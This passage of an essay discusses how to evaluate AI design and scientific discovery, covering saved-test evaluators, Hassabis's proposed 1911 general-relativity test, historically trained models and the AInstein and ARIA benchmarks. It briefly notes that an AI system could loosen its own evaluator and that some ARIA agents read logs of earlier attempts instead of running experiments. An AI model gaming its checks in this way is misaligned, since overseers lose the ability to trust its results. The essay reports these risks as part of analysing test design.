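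Pieces that pass their own tests may still not work together. Suppose the architect chooses a heating system for a house with 200 square feet of windows, then adds another 200 to improve the view. If each square foot of window loses half a BTU per hour for every degree of difference between inside and outside, then at a difference of 75 degrees the new windows lose 0.5 × 200 × 75, or 7,500 BTU per hour. Even after subtracting what the wall in their place would have lost, the heating may now be too weak to keep the house warm.

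Simon warned that a finished design can violate a requirement it met earlier because the architect has since forgotten it. Programmers guard against this by saving each requirement as a test and running all the tests after every change. An AI system could do the same for a house, but it would still miss any requirement that neither it nor anyone else had thought of.

Saved tests also can't settle conflicts between requirements. Simon quotes an account of British battleship design in which about fourteen departments had to agree on the final details. They resolved conflicts at conferences, where they looked for the compromise that would reduce the ship's value least. An evaluator could have compared the options only after somebody had decided how much armour to give up for a little extra speed.

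An AI system could add requirements to its own evaluator as it discovered them, but it could also make the evaluator easier to satisfy, so someone outside the search has to approve the changes. This makes full automation difficult, though AI can still do plenty of the work on each part.

### Could an AI trained on the knowledge of 1911 discover general relativity?

In February 2026, Hassabis proposed a test that seems to combine most of these difficulties. Developers would train an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that if this is possible, "that would be AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

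The simplest evaluator would check whether the system's equations are equivalent to Einstein's. This test can be exact because we already have the answer. An evaluator built in 1911 would have had to rely on observations, and a wrong theory could have passed. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall showed that Mercury's orbit could be explained if gravity weakened with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. This change rotates the orbit by about 0.104 extra arcseconds per revolution, which adds up to the missing 43 arcseconds over the roughly 415 revolutions Mercury makes each century. The Moon's orbit rules out Hall's formula, but an evaluator that tested only Mercury would give it full marks.

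The number of attempts also matters. If a system wrote 10,000 theories and one was general relativity, a modern evaluator could pick it out, but a physicist given the same list in 1911 would not have known which theory to believe. A stricter test would make the system choose one theory and defend it using only the evidence available at the time.

The system also has a considerable head start, because by 1911 Einstein had published the idea that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. He had also predicted that the Sun bends starlight, though by only about half the amount that general relativity gives. If the examiners ask for a new theory of gravity, they have also chosen the problem for the system.

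Early attempts at similar tests have mostly failed. 张 reports that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on texts from before 1900 and gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, which strongly hints at general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the modern idea of photons. Usually, however, it imitated the language of old physics without understanding how the phenomena were related.

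Keeping later knowledge out of a model is difficult too. Nick Levine and colleagues trained one on material that was supposed to end in 1930, but the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Some documents were misdated, and digitization had introduced other errors. Better data could fix much of this, and larger models might do better than the ones these independent projects built, so the failures are weak evidence about what is possible in principle.

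Other tests don't need a historical model. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) turns known discoveries into puzzles without the usual technical terms, so that the answer is harder to recite. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, tests AI scientists in simulated worlds with hidden rules. If the rules are new, the answers can't be in the training data, but some agents tried to read the logs of earlier attempts instead of working out the rules from experiments.

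These tests can show that a system can find an explanation that is new to it. They can't show that it would recognize a good explanation when nobody has the answer, or choose a problem worth years of work. Including historical dead ends would help test whether it can recognize a good explanation. In 1846 astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by predicting another planet, and they found Neptune. Later they explained Mercury's orbit the same way and spent decades looking for a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. To do well on both cases, a system would have to judge whether an anomaly calls for a new planet or a new theory.

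A test of open-ended discovery would have to use a question that is still unanswered. The examiners would have no equations to compare with the system's answer and might have to wait for new evidence, as physicists did until astronomers measured the bending of starlight during the solar eclipse of 1919.
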